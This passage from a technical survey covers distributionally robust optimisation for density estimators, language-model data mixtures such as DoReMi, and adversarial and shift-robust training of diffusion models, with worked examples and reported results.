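A robust model usually does worse on average. Duchi and Namkoong give an example without labels, estimating a mean under squared loss, which is equivalent to fitting a normal distribution with fixed variance. Suppose that 90% of thermometer readings follow N(0, 1), 10% follow N(5, 1), and we fit N(m, 1) to all of them. Maximum likelihood sets m to 0.5. As α approaches zero, the CVaR solution moves to 2.5, halfway between the two groups, even though the method has no group labels. The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) falls by 7 nats on the smaller group but rises by 2 nats over all readings. The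 robust model also has its highest density at 2.5, where there are few readings. A mixture of two normal distributions would fit both groups, so the trade-off arises because the model is limited to a single normal distribution.

Robust training can also require more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with n training examples, the excess worst-case loss shrinks as n^(−1/max(κ, 2)), up to a logarithmic factor, and that no method can do better in general. For the chi-squared divergence, κ is 2, and halving the excess loss takes about four times as much data, as in ordinary training. For k = 1.5 it takes about eight times as much, and for k = 1.1 about 2,000 times. Smaller values of k give larger balls, in which rare examples can strongly affect the worst case.

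These rates assume that the loss lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, but the NLL of many density models has no such bounds. Whether the worst case is even finite depends on the tails of the data. If a normal model is fitted to data from a Laplace distribution, the worst-case NLL is finite over a chi-squared ball but infinite over any KL ball, because the squared distance in the NLL grows faster than the KL divergence added by moving weight to distant points.

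For classifiers, reweighting can improve accuracy on a rare subpopulation with little loss on the majority. Duchi and Namkoong trained digit classifiers on data that was 90% handwritten digits and 10% typed digits. Chi-squared DRO reduced the error on typed digits from 2.1% to 0.61% and lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points. When the training data contained no typed digits, the error on typed digits fell only from 17.4% to 16.8%, and the error on typed 6s rose.

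### Why robust training can return the ordinary classifier

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) answers no for f-divergence balls. Its first theorem uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It shows that if one classifier has a lower error rate than another on the training distribution, it also has a lower worst-case error rate over the ball, unless the worst case has already reached 100%.

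The proof relies on the loss having only two values. Suppose the adversary gives different weights to different errors. Replacing these weights with their average leaves the expected loss unchanged and, because f is convex, does not increase the divergence. The same holds for the correct answers. The adversary therefore needs only one weight for errors and one for correct answers, and the worst case depends only on the ordinary error rate e. For a chi-squared ball of radius ρ it is

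e + √( ρ e(1 − e) )

until it reaches 1. With ρ = 0.5, an error rate of 10% becomes 31% and one of 20% becomes 48%, whichever examples the classifier gets wrong.

In practice, classifiers train on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, robust training on such a loss still has a solution that picks the most probable class under the training distribution. Suppose a robust classifier instead chose "dog" for a picture more likely to show a cat. The adversary must then have raised the weight of dogs relative to cats. But it could raise the loss further, without increasing the divergence, by moving some weight back to cats, which the classifier gets wrong, so its original weights could not have been the worst ones.

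Hu and colleagues address this by letting the adversary reweight only whole groups, such as classes. They measured the worst error under shifts in class proportions on Adult, a census dataset. It was 30.4% for both ordinary training and f-divergence DRO. The grouped method reduced it to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%.

### Why this result does not apply to density estimation

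Reweighting can change the underlying probabilities without changing a classifier's decision. Suppose 90% of sentences with a certain opening come from news stories and 10% from reviews. Under CVaR with α = 0.5, the adversary can at most double either weight, so the share of reviews can range from 0 to 20%. A classifier that guesses "news" is wrong at most 20% of the time, while one that guesses "review" may always be wrong, so robust training still chooses "news", as ordinary training does.

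A model that has to output the probability of each source should move away from the training distribution, in which a review has a probability of 10%. To minimise the worst-case log loss, it should raise this probability to 20%, which gives the mixture with the highest entropy in the set. This reduces the worst-case loss from 0.79 to 0.72 bits. To minimise the worst-case regret, it should instead lower the probability to 7.6%.

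Hu and colleagues' theorem therefore does not carry over to density estimators, which output the distribution itself and use the same log loss in training and testing. The outcome is the same in the case covered earlier, regret over a KL ball around a continuous distribution, where the exact reference distribution is already optimal.

Another of their results, more relevant to density estimation, is that for models with a single numerical output, f-divergence DRO is equivalent to ordinary training with a steeper loss, at least in the sense that the two share a stationary point. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues warn that this sensitivity can harm regression as well as classification, and it is a serious problem for language models.

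### Protecting a language model against a change of topic

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on mixtures of Yelp reviews and newswire text, then tested them on reviews alone. They report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average negative log-likelihood per word in bits. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32, or 5 bits per word. With the same number of reviews but enough newswire text to make reviews 10% of the training sentences, the perplexity rose to 43, or 5.43 bits.

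Applying CVaR to individual sentences raised the perplexity, to over 80 with α = 0.2, because the worst fifth of the data can consist of garbled sentences unlike any real test set. Oren and colleagues instead let the adversary change only the proportions of topics. Latent Dirichlet allocation automatically sorts the sentences into ten topics by the words they contain.

They also change the loss, because some topics are harder to predict than others. Here is a simplified version of one of their examples. Each review is one of two equally likely sentences, so reviews have an entropy of 1 bit. Each news item is one of four, so news has an entropy of 2 bits. Reviews make up 10% of the training data, but the test data could come from either topic. The model only has to choose how much total probability to give reviews.

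| Objective | Probability of reviews | Log loss, reviews | Log loss, news | Regret, reviews | Regret, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 10% | 4.32 | 2.15 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| Lowest worst log loss | 33% | 2.58 | 2.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| Lowest worst regret | 50% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Minimising the worst log loss favours news because news is less predictable, as it favoured noisy pictures over clean ones in the earlier example. Oren and colleagues found that CVaR with plain log loss made their models focus almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories.

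Topic CVaR subtracts an estimate of each topic's entropy from the loss. The estimate comes from a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. Subtracting it removes the difficulty within each topic but not the unpredictability of which topic comes next. The objective therefore equals the worst regret only if α is small enough for the adversary to choose any single topic.

During training, the adversary ranks the topics from highest to lowest average loss so far and gives each in turn the largest weight allowed until the total reaches 100%. Suppose three topics, in that order, make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, and α is 0.2. The first topic can have at most five times its share, so it gets 50%. The second gets the remaining 50%, and the third gets nothing. To stabilise training, Oren and colleagues kept every topic at no less than a tenth of its original share and never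 set α below 0.2.

When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR lowered the perplexity on reviews from 43 to about 37.5. In bits per word, this reversed almost half of the increase caused by adding the news. The result was close to that of a version that was given the source corpus of each sentence. Perplexity also fell by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Without the baseline, the method was less robust when reviews were scarce. A poor choice of α raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points.

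### Choosing training data by excess loss

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use a similar objective to decide how much of each kind of text a language model should train on. They first train a small reference model on an initial mixture. A second small model, the proxy, then trains by group DRO on its excess loss over the reference:

minimise over θ: max over weights w of Σ_i w_i ( L_i(θ) − L_i(reference) )

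L_i is the average negative log-likelihood per token in domain i, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. At each step, the algorithm multiplies every weight by the exponential of that domain's excess loss, rescales the weights, and mixes in 0.1% of a uniform distribution. Two equally weighted domains with excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, for example, would get weights of about 55% and 45%. Xie and colleagues then discard the proxy and train a larger model in the ordinary way on data sampled using the average weights over the whole run.

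DoReMi was tested on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains. The reference and proxy models had 280 million parameters each, and the final model had 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

| | Default mixture | DoReMi mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Pile-CC (general web text) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Share of Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
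| Share of ArXiv papers | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Average NLL per token across domains | 1.64 | 1.40 |
| NLL per token in the worst domain | 1.71 | 1.46 |

The new mixture also raised average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 percentage points, and the model reached the old mixture's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The NLL fell in all 22 domains, including those that lost most of their share. The model is therefore better on every possible mixture of these domains, which is a strong form of protection against group shifts.

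Such an improvement without a trade-off means the default mixture was inefficient. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples, and that very unpredictable ones also need few because the uniform predictions a model starts with are already close to correct for them. Training on the domains in between may then help with all the others.

The gains were less clear on the GLaM dataset, which has only eight domains. The first round of DoReMi did about as well as equal weights. A second round, which used the first round's weights to train a new reference model, matched the performance of a mixture that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

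Excess loss is only a rough substitute for regret. Suppose two domains each have an entropy of 2 bits per token. In the first, the reference model has a loss of 2.9 and the proxy 3.0. In the second, their losses are 2.1 and 2.4. The proxy's regret is higher in the first domain, at 1.0 bits compared with 0.4, but its excess loss is higher in the second, so DoReMi shifts weight there. A domain that the reference learned badly can therefore remain underweighted. Training the reference with better domain weights, as in the second round on GLaM, may reduce this problem.

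The method also became less reliable with a larger proxy. The mixture from a 1-billion-parameter proxy still improved the 8-billion-parameter model, but by less than the mixture from the 280-million-parameter proxy, and it gave more weight to a different collection of web text. The larger proxy was worse than an ordinary model of the same size in all 22 domains, but an ordinary model trained on the proxy's mixture beat the baseline in 19 of them. The benefit therefore came from the data mixture rather than from robust training. Xie and colleagues leave open how far the weights carry over to larger models.

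### Models that fit every training example

Group DRO can fail in large classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) point out that a network can fit its training data perfectly. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the adversary has no high-loss group to give more weight to, yet the network can still generalise poorly to new examples from some groups. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO worked when combined with a strong penalty on large parameters or with early stopping. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points in one language task and two image tasks.

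A language model can come close to zero loss on every training text, but it cannot reach it because its probabilities must sum to 1. A model that has memorised a million different documents still needs about 20 bits to identify each one, which is 0.02 bits per token for documents of 1,000 tokens. After the first few words, it can predict the rest with near certainty, much like a classifier that has memorised its labels. A continuous density model can place ever narrower spikes on the training points, which lowers the training loss in every group without limit.

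The objection should be much weaker when a model sees each text only once. The model's loss on a text it has not yet trained on is a fair estimate of its loss on new text of the same kind, so a group on which the model generalises badly also has a high training loss. DoReMi's larger proxy failed, but Xie and colleagues attribute the failure to its training method, which scales the loss of each domain instead of drawing more examples from it.

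However, reweighting can bring the problem back by making the model train repeatedly on small domains. Xie and colleagues trained on about 105 billion tokens, and their weights raised the share of PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, from 0.27% to 2.74%. If the Pile's 800 GB of text contain roughly 200 billion tokens, the model would train on each of these papers about five times.

The experiments of Oren and colleagues fall between the two cases. They trained for about three passes over the mixture with 10% reviews. Stopping ordinary training when perplexity on reviews was best did not help much, which suggests that the main problem was the balance between topics rather than memorisation.

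### Reweighting errors in tables

*Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov, 2024) applies reweighting to models that learn by filling in hidden entries of a table. The hidden entries serve as the correct answers, so no one has to label the data. After ordinary training, the method makes a specialised copy of the model for each categorical column, such as occupation, in one of two ways. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to rows where the model got that column wrong. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains on a separate validation set balanced across the column's categories. For each new row, the method uses the copy with the highest reconstruction loss and passes its internal features to a classifier.

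JTT depends on the model making errors, so it would have nothing to reweight if the model reconstructed every training entry correctly. DFR avoids this problem by using separate data. DFR consistently did better than JTT on a bank marketing dataset and a census dataset, and Ghosh and colleagues report AUROC gains of 14% and 25% over ordinary training.

These gains are weak evidence of protection against a worst-case shift. Neither method solves a min-max problem, and the figures measure a supervised classifier's overall performance, not its performance on the worst subgroup. The source of the gains is also unclear. DFR is described as retraining only the part of the model that reconstructs the column, which would leave the classifier's input features unchanged. However, a diagram of the method indicates that it retrains the encoder too.

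## Diffusion models under perturbation and shift

A diffusion model's input can change at several points. Its training images may contain noise, an attacker may interfere during generation, and the model's own errors at one denoising step alter the input to every later step. The data at deployment may also follow a different distribution from the training data. Researchers have adapted adversarial training and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to these problems, but they first had to define the correct output for a changed input.

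### Why a denoiser's output should move with its input

Most diffusion models learn the score indirectly, by predicting noise. Training mixes a clean picture x₀ with standard normal noise η:

x_t = a·x₀ + b·η, with a² + b² = 1

As the time t increases, a falls and b rises. The network receives x_t and t and outputs an estimate η̂ of the noise, and training minimises

E‖η̂(x_t, t) − η‖²

The best possible output is the average noise over all the mixtures that could have produced x_t, which equals −b times the score at x_t.

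Adversarial training of a classifier penalises any change in the output when the input changes. Applied to a denoiser, this gives

invariance penalty: ‖η̂(x_t + bδ, t) − η̂(x_t, t)‖²

However, the perturbed input x_t + bδ equals a·x₀ + b(η + δ). It contains the same clean picture and the noise η + δ, so the correct output has moved by δ. A function whose output moves along with its input in this way is equivariant. In *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025) therefore use a different term:

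equivariance penalty: ‖η̂(x_t + bδ, t) − [η̂(x_t, t) + δ]‖²

The invariance principle for classifiers also applies to diffusion models, with the predicted clean image in place of the label. A noise estimate η̂ gives an estimate of the clean image, (x_t − b·η̂)/a. If the input moves by bδ and the noise estimate moves by δ, the two changes cancel and the estimated image stays the same. Equivariance of the predicted noise is therefore equivalent to invariance of the predicted image.

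But a noisy input does not determine the clean picture, and a perturbation makes some candidates more probable than others. An exact denoiser's output should therefore usually move by less than δ. For one-dimensional normal data with variance v, it moves by the fraction

b²/(a²v + b²)

of δ, which is 1 only if the data do not vary at all.

In this example, let L be the weight of the penalty times the mean square of δ. With the equivariance penalty, the best linear denoiser is the one that would be exact for data with variance v/(1 + L). With the invariance penalty, it is the one for variance v + L·b²/a². The table shows the results for a² = b² = ½ and L = 1, in a wide direction with variance 1 and a narrow one with variance 0.01.

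| Training | Output change as a share of δ, wide direction | Variance this implies | Output change as a share of δ, narrow direction | Variance this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.50 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| With equivariance penalty | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| With invariance penalty | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

The invariance penalty raises the implied variance in the narrow direction a hundredfold. Photographs have many such directions, so a model trained with this penalty should generate pictures full of noise. The penalty that Yeats and colleagues placed on fast-changing scores has the same kind of bias. The equivariance penalty instead halves both variances, which should make generated pictures smoother and less varied.

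### The training algorithm

Each training step of Briglia and colleagues' method has four parts:

1. Draw a clean picture, a time and some noise, and form x_t.
2. Draw a random δ with every coordinate between −r and r.
3. Take one step of the fast gradient sign method to increase ‖η̂(x_t + bδ, t) − η̂(x_t, t)‖², then bring δ back within the limit r.
4. Update the network on the ordinary loss plus a weighted equivariance penalty.

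A cheaper version skips the third part and uses the random δ.

The attack in the third part searches for the largest change in output, even though some change is correct. It is the counterpart of raw sensitivity, and searching for the largest departure from equivariance would be a different attack. In the normal example, the exact denoiser's output changes most along narrow directions, where the equivariance penalty does the least harm, so searching for the largest change in output may limit the damage to an accurate model.

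The perturbation limit depends on the noise level. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the limit is b² plus a random amount between about 0.016 and 0.063, so it is around 1 when the input is almost pure noise and a few hundredths when the picture is nearly clean. Briglia and colleagues found that large perturbations at the stage where a picture's content takes shape could merge separate groups of pictures. Without the random amount, the method could leave noise in the data.

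Adversarially training a diffusion model takes about 2.5 times as long as standard training, according to the revised version of *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (2026). Generating an image takes no longer than usual.

### Results on noisy and clean training data

Briglia and colleagues began with synthetic data, where the true distribution is known. One three-dimensional dataset lies near the plane x + y + z = 30, and another consists of three normal clusters. They added either strong noise around the data or outliers spread uniformly through the space. On the plane dataset, both distorted the paths that an ordinary model follows from noise to data. Invariance training made the paths diverge, while equivariance training brought them close to the centre of the data. On the three clusters, equivariance training kept the clusters separate and the paths straighter than ordinary training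 did. The evidence for these results is plots of the paths, without error values.

Briglia and colleagues ran a larger synthetic test on butterfly pictures with 3,072 coordinates each. They kept the 25 directions that account for 70% of the variance and sampled new pictures from a normal distribution along them. The error of a generated picture is its distance from this 25-dimensional subspace. On clean data, ordinary and equivariance training did about equally well. When 90% of the training pictures contained Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, equivariance training had a much lower error than ordinary training. Invariance training with a penalty weight of 0.3 failed to learn the distribution. Reducing the weight to 0.03 helped, but invariance training still did far worse than the other methods.

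For photographs, the main measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It summarises the features that an image classifier extracts from real and from generated pictures, then measures the distance between the two summaries, so lower is better. Invariance training on CIFAR-10 gave an FID of 356.9, compared with 7.2 for ordinary training.

The next table compares ordinary and equivariance training. The first three datasets use 1,000 sampling steps. In the noisy cases, 90% of the training images contain Gaussian noise, but the FID measures distance from clean images. For scale, CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

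| Dataset | Noise in training pictures | FID, ordinary | FID, equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 7.2 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 58.1 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 102.7 | 24.8 |
| CelebA | None | 3.5 | 19.8 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 54.9 | 14.5 |
| CelebA | 0.2 | 96.0 | 16.5 |
| LSUN Bedroom | None | 9.9 | 57.1 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 0.1 | 53.8 | 44.1 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 0.2 | 95.9 | 44.3 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 0.1 | 97.6 | 83.8 |
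| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 0.2 | 129.4 | 80.3 |

The method removes a great deal of noise without any information about how strong the noise is or which pictures contain it. But it makes FID much worse on clean data. The increase is fourfold on CIFAR-10 and nearly sixfold on the other two datasets, though Briglia and colleagues describe it as slight. With DDIM, a deterministic sampler, the FID on clean data rises from 11.6 to 31.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 6.2 to 17.6 on CelebA.

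On the three datasets with results for clean images, equivariance training did better with noisy images than with clean ones. This fits the calculation for normal data. The penalty shrinks both real variation and noise, and removing added noise does no harm. The method would probably also remove film grain that was a real feature of the photographs.

The adversarial step matters. With only random perturbations, the CIFAR-10 FID was 79.2 at noise level 0.1, which is worse than with ordinary training, and 68.0 at noise level 0.2.

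Briglia and colleagues also report less memorisation in the robust model. They generated 50,000 images from each CIFAR-10 model and compared them with the training set using the features of a large vision model. The robust model produced fewer near-duplicates, but part of this difference could arise because its images are smoother and so resemble all real photographs less closely.

### Attacks during generation

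An attacker who can change the intermediate images can try to disrupt generation. At each attacked step, Briglia and colleagues search for the perturbation of x_t that most changes the mean of the next image. The perturbation's size is limited to the standard deviation of that step's noise, so it stays within the range the sampler normally handles.

Under a 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on 250 of the 1,000 steps, the ordinary model had an FID of 55.7 and the robust model 22.7. When the attack covered every step, the FIDs were 248.1 and 128.6. A stronger version, which averaged the attack gradient over five draws of noise because sampling is random, raised the robust model's FID only slightly, to 25.9 for 250 steps and 132.6 for all 1,000.

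Equivariance offers a direct explanation for this resistance. The sampler computes the next picture from x_t and the estimated clean picture. If the estimate hardly changes, the attacker can affect the next picture only through x_t. However, the robust model also fails when the attacker targets most steps.

Briglia and colleagues present the attack as a way to study the model rather than as a practical threat. Anyone who can write to the sampler's memory at every step could just replace the finished picture. A more realistic attacker alters a photograph before the model receives it. Here, *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023) defines an adversarial example as a real picture with a small change that makes it improbable under the model. Since that probability is impractical to compute, the attack maximises the noise-prediction loss instead.

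### The shift that a sampler creates

Even without an attacker, a diffusion model receives different inputs during generation than during training. In training, x_t is a real picture with noise added, but during generation it is the model's own output from the previous step, including any errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, a term from work on language models, which learn from real text but generate text by continuing from their own earlier words.

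The errors can accumulate. If the starting noise and each of ten denoising steps contribute an error of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, the standard bound on the error of the final picture is 0.11 nats. Samplers that take fewer, larger steps to save time make each step harder to learn, because the usual Gaussian approximation to a denoising step is accurate only for small steps or Gaussian data.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, treat the mismatch as a distribution shift. Let P_t be the true distribution of noisy pictures at step t. The adversary chooses a joint distribution Q of two successive pictures, with Q_t and Q_{t+1} for the distribution of each. The objective is

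minimise over θ: Σ_t max over Q of KL( Q(x_t | x_{t+1}) ‖ q_θ(x_t | x_{t+1}) )

subject to KL(P_{t+1} ‖ Q_{t+1}) ≤ ρ and Q_t = P_t

where the divergence is an average over x_{t+1} drawn from Q. The first constraint is a reversed KL ball, so Q can include the model's own imperfect outputs even if they never occur under P_{t+1}.

Under the second constraint, a denoising step should produce P_t whatever distribution it receives. Because the target is fixed, the problem resembles robust classification more than robust density estimation, where every shift changes the target.

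Wang and colleagues prove that errors stop accumulating if the starting noise is within ρ of its true distribution and the worst-case loss at every step, taken over a ball of radius ρ around the true distribution, is at most ρ. If the model's output distribution at step t + 1 lies in that step's ball, the loss on it is at most ρ, because the worst case covers every distribution in the ball. The next output distribution then lies in the next ball, so the final image's distribution is within ρ of the truth however many steps there are. The condition is demanding because the loss must be no larger than the radius of the ball it has to cover, and the theorem does not show that training can achieve it.

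To make the objective computable, Wang and colleagues show that it is equivalent to predicting noise from a perturbed input:

E‖η̂(x_t + δ, t) − η − δ/b‖²

for some perturbation δ that depends on x₀ and η. Here δ is in pixel units, so dividing it by b gives the extra noise, and the target again moves with the input. The right δ is unknown. They prove that it is probably small and then train against the worst one:

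minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖η̂(x_t + δ, t) − η − δ/b‖² ]

This last step is a conservative substitute. It covers the unknown perturbation if that perturbation lies within the limit r, but also many others that the sampler may never produce.

To save time, Wang and colleagues use free adversarial training instead of PGD. Each gradient computation updates both δ and the network, and they repeat this three or five times per batch. In their comparison, free training was 2.6 times as fast as PGD training and produced images of similar or better quality.

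### Gains in sample quality

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ADM, a pretrained diffusion model, and measured its FID with different samplers. The random sampler in the table adds fresh noise at each step, while DDIM does not. One comparison model received the same amount of extra training with the ordinary loss. Another used ADM-IP, an earlier method that adds Gaussian noise to the input.

| Dataset and sampler | Steps | Original | More ordinary training | ADM-IP | Adversarial training |
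|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 5 | 37.99 | 36.91 | 47.57 | 37.15 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 50 | 4.55 | 4.34 | 3.42 | 3.34 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 5 | 34.28 | 29.30 | 43.15 | 26.38 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 50 | 4.68 | 4.15 | 4.89 | 3.07 |
| ImageNet, random | 5 | 76.92 | 78.87 | 67.12 | 45.65 |
| ImageNet, random | 50 | 5.30 | 5.26 | 3.83 | 4.01 |
| ImageNet, DDIM | 5 | 60.07 | 60.32 | 76.51 | 43.04 |
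| ImageNet, DDIM | 50 | 5.65 | 5.48 | 6.94 | 4.67 |

Adversarial training was best in six of the eight cases and close to the best in the other two. Continuing ordinary training usually changed little, so extra computation alone does not explain the gains. The improvement on ImageNet was large with few sampling steps, which supports the idea that the method reduces the sampler's mismatch.

ADM-IP perturbs the input but leaves the target η unchanged, which in the normal example has the same effect as an invariance penalty. Its pictures were worse than the original model's in three of the four five-step tests, but it gave the best result on ImageNet with 50 random steps. Evidently a model can have a weak form of invariance and still produce good pictures, even though the strong form ruined them in Briglia and colleagues' experiment.

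The size of the perturbation probably also explains why adversarial training improved clean images here but harmed them in the earlier experiments. The largest settings Wang and colleagues considered, five steps of length 0.5, change a CIFAR-10 image by a total length of at most 2.5, or about 0.045 per coordinate. Briglia and colleagues allow changes of about 0.5 per coordinate at the midpoint between image and noise. Their method also has a different purpose, removing noise from the training data.

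Briglia and colleagues found that speeding up sampling by cutting it from 1,000 steps to 300 raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's FID to 224.4, while the robust model's FID was 37.9. But the ordinary model that Wang and colleagues started from had an FID of 4.55 with 50 random steps. The robust model's advantage at 300 steps may therefore come more from the particular ordinary model and sampler Briglia and colleagues used than from robustness in general.

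Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to consistency models, which turn noise into a picture in one or a few steps. These models learn to imitate a numerical solver, and adversarial training perturbs the solver's output to allow for its errors. With eight steps, the FID of a text-to-image model based on Stable Diffusion fell from 12.62 to 10.68, while a standard score for how well pictures match their captions stayed about the same.

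These tests measure image quality under the sampler's own errors, not resistance to an attacker. In this area, "adversarial" can also refer to GAN-style training. *ADT* (2025) addresses the same mismatch by fine-tuning a diffusion model against a discriminator, without searching for worst-case perturbations.

### Learning one distribution and facing another

If the data themselves change, the correct score changes with them. Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, ask how small the error can be in this situation. The learner receives n examples from a reference distribution P₀. An adversary then picks any distribution Q₀ within W2 distance ε of P₀, and the learner receives no examples from it. The same forward process adds noise to both, producing P_t and Q_t at time t. The learned score ŝ has to match the score of Q_t on data from Q_t:

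R(ŝ) = max over Q₀ of E[ 1/(T − t₀) · ∫ E_{Q_t}‖ŝ(x, t) − ∇log q_t(x)‖² dt ]

This error is measured against a target that changes. The integral runs from the earliest time t₀ to the final time T, and the outer expectation averages over the training examples.

The earliest time t₀ must be greater than zero because a Wasserstein ball includes distributions made of point masses, which have no score. Adding Gaussian noise gives any of them a smooth, positive density, but with very little noise that density is still extremely steep around each former point mass, so the possible error grows without limit as t₀ approaches zero.

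A short calculation shows how large the error can be for a model that knows the reference score exactly. Suppose the optimal transport plan moves a point y of P₀ to a point x of Q₀. At time t₀, the noise has turned them into normal distributions with centres a·y and a·x and variance b². The KL divergence between these is a²‖x − y‖²/(2b²). Averaging over the whole plan gives

KL(Q_{t₀} ‖ P_{t₀}) ≤ ε²/(2τ), with τ = b²/a² = e^(t₀) − 1

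For small t₀, τ is nearly equal to t₀.

Noise makes the two distributions more alike over time. The KL divergence between them falls at a rate equal to half the mean squared difference between their scores. The total squared difference from t₀ to T is therefore at most twice the initial divergence, so R is at most ε²/(τ(T − t₀)).

Luo and colleagues extend this to a score learned from n examples in d dimensions. When τ is at most 1, their method satisfies

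R(ŝ) ≤ C/( (n + 1)(T − t₀)τ^(d/2) ) + 2ε²/( (T − t₀)τ )

The constant C depends on d and on the radius D of a ball that contains all the reference data. The first term is the statistical error from learning P₀, and the second is the error from the shift. For small t₀, the second term is about 2ε²/(t₀(T − t₀)).

With t₀ = 0.005 and T = 5, a shift of ε = 0.02 adds 0.032 to the bound, and a shift of 0.04 adds 0.128. Doubling the shift quadruples the increase because the score changes roughly in proportion to a small shift in the data, and the risk depends on the square of that change.

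### Why more data cannot remove the cost of a shift

The shift term does not contain n. Luo and colleagues prove that this is not a weakness of their method. For a reference distribution that is uniform on a cube, every possible estimator has a risk of at least

0.00025 · ε²/(t₀(T − t₀))

if t₀ is at most about 0.006, T is at least 2t₀ and ε is at most √t₀.

A fine ripple in the density shows how such an error arises. Suppose the adversary moves probability by about ε to create ripples with a wavelength of about √t₀. This changes the density by a fraction of about ε/√t₀ and the score, which is the slope of the log-density, by about ε/t₀. Noise erases the ripples after a further time of about t₀, and over that time the squared score error of about ε²/t₀² adds up to about ε²/t₀. The condition that ε is at most √t₀ keeps the density from falling below zero.

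The adversary can also create the opposite ripple, with peaks in place of troughs. Both distributions lie in the ball, and an estimate close to the score of one must be far from the score of the other. Even infinitely many examples from P₀ are not enough to determine which ripple the learner will face. Only data from the new distribution, or an assumption that rules out some shifts, could help.

More data reduces the statistical term in the bound above. In two dimensions, with D = √2 and ε = 0.02, about 14,000 examples reduce it to the size of the shift term, after which further data can at most halve the total. In ten dimensions, with D = √10, reducing it to the size of the shift term takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ examples.

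The method behind the bound places a small normal distribution, created by the forward process, around each training point and mixes in one broad normal distribution, called a Gaussian blanket. This keeps the estimated density from becoming too small in regions with few examples, where the KL divergence could otherwise be very large. In the two-dimensional example, the blanket receives about 4% of the total weight.

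This estimator does not use ε, yet Luo and colleagues prove that no estimator has a better rate for any ε up to √t₀. So an accurate fit to the reference distribution is already close to optimal, much as it was for KL balls with regret and for W1 balls with W1 error. Robust training could improve the result by at most a constant factor, though that factor may not be small, since the constants in the upper and lower bounds on the shift term differ by a factor of about 8,000.

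### From the score to generated pictures, and the limits of the theory

The same two terms appear in the error of the generated data. If generation stops at time t₀, the KL divergence from the shifted distribution Q_{t₀} to the model's output is at most a statistical term plus ε²/τ. With t₀ = 0.005 and ε = 0.02, the shift contributes up to 0.08 nats. This is finite, whereas regret over a Wasserstein ball without added noise is infinite. However, the bound applies to slightly noisy data, and stopping the denoising process earlier reduces the shift term only by leaving more noise in the output.

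Real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. If the reference data lie in an unknown linear subspace of known dimension k, with k at least 2, Luo and colleagues can replace d with k in the rate of the statistical term. They use half of the examples to estimate the subspace and the other half to fit the density within it. The shift term stays the same because the adversary may move data out of the subspace.

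Several conditions limit how far these results apply to practical image models. The rates assume a fixed dimension, and the constant C grows exponentially with it. The finite-sample results require data with compact support, although the shift term in the upper bound does not. For high-dimensional data, the lower bound covers only very small shifts. If the remaining noise has a standard deviation of one brightness step, the condition on ε lets a CIFAR-10 image move a total distance of at most about one step, or 1/55 of a step per coordinate. The upper bound applies to larger shifts, but it may be far from the best possible.

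The theory assumes one particular forward process and a sampler that follows the reverse process exactly in continuous time, so it leaves out the step-size errors that Wang and colleagues try to correct. Luo and colleagues show that a ReLU network can approximate their estimator to any chosen accuracy, but it is still an open problem whether the usual training of a large network finds a score with the same guarantee.

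## Corrupted training data

Robustness can also mean tolerance of errors in the training data. A thermometer may record a wrong value, or someone may plant false documents on websites that a language model will train on. Robust statistics, the field that studies this problem, assumes that some training points are bad and gives unusual points less weight. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) gives them more weight, in case they are more common in future data.

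### The same reweighting in opposite directions

Because the corruption comes before the modeller's choice, the modeller can search the data for traces of it. Blanchet and colleagues therefore contrast DRO's pessimistic objective with an optimistic one:

DRO: minimise over θ: max over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)]

robust statistics: minimise over θ: min over Q in 𝓡 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)]

𝒫 is the ambiguity set. 𝓡, the rectification set, contains distributions that the data might have had before the corruption.

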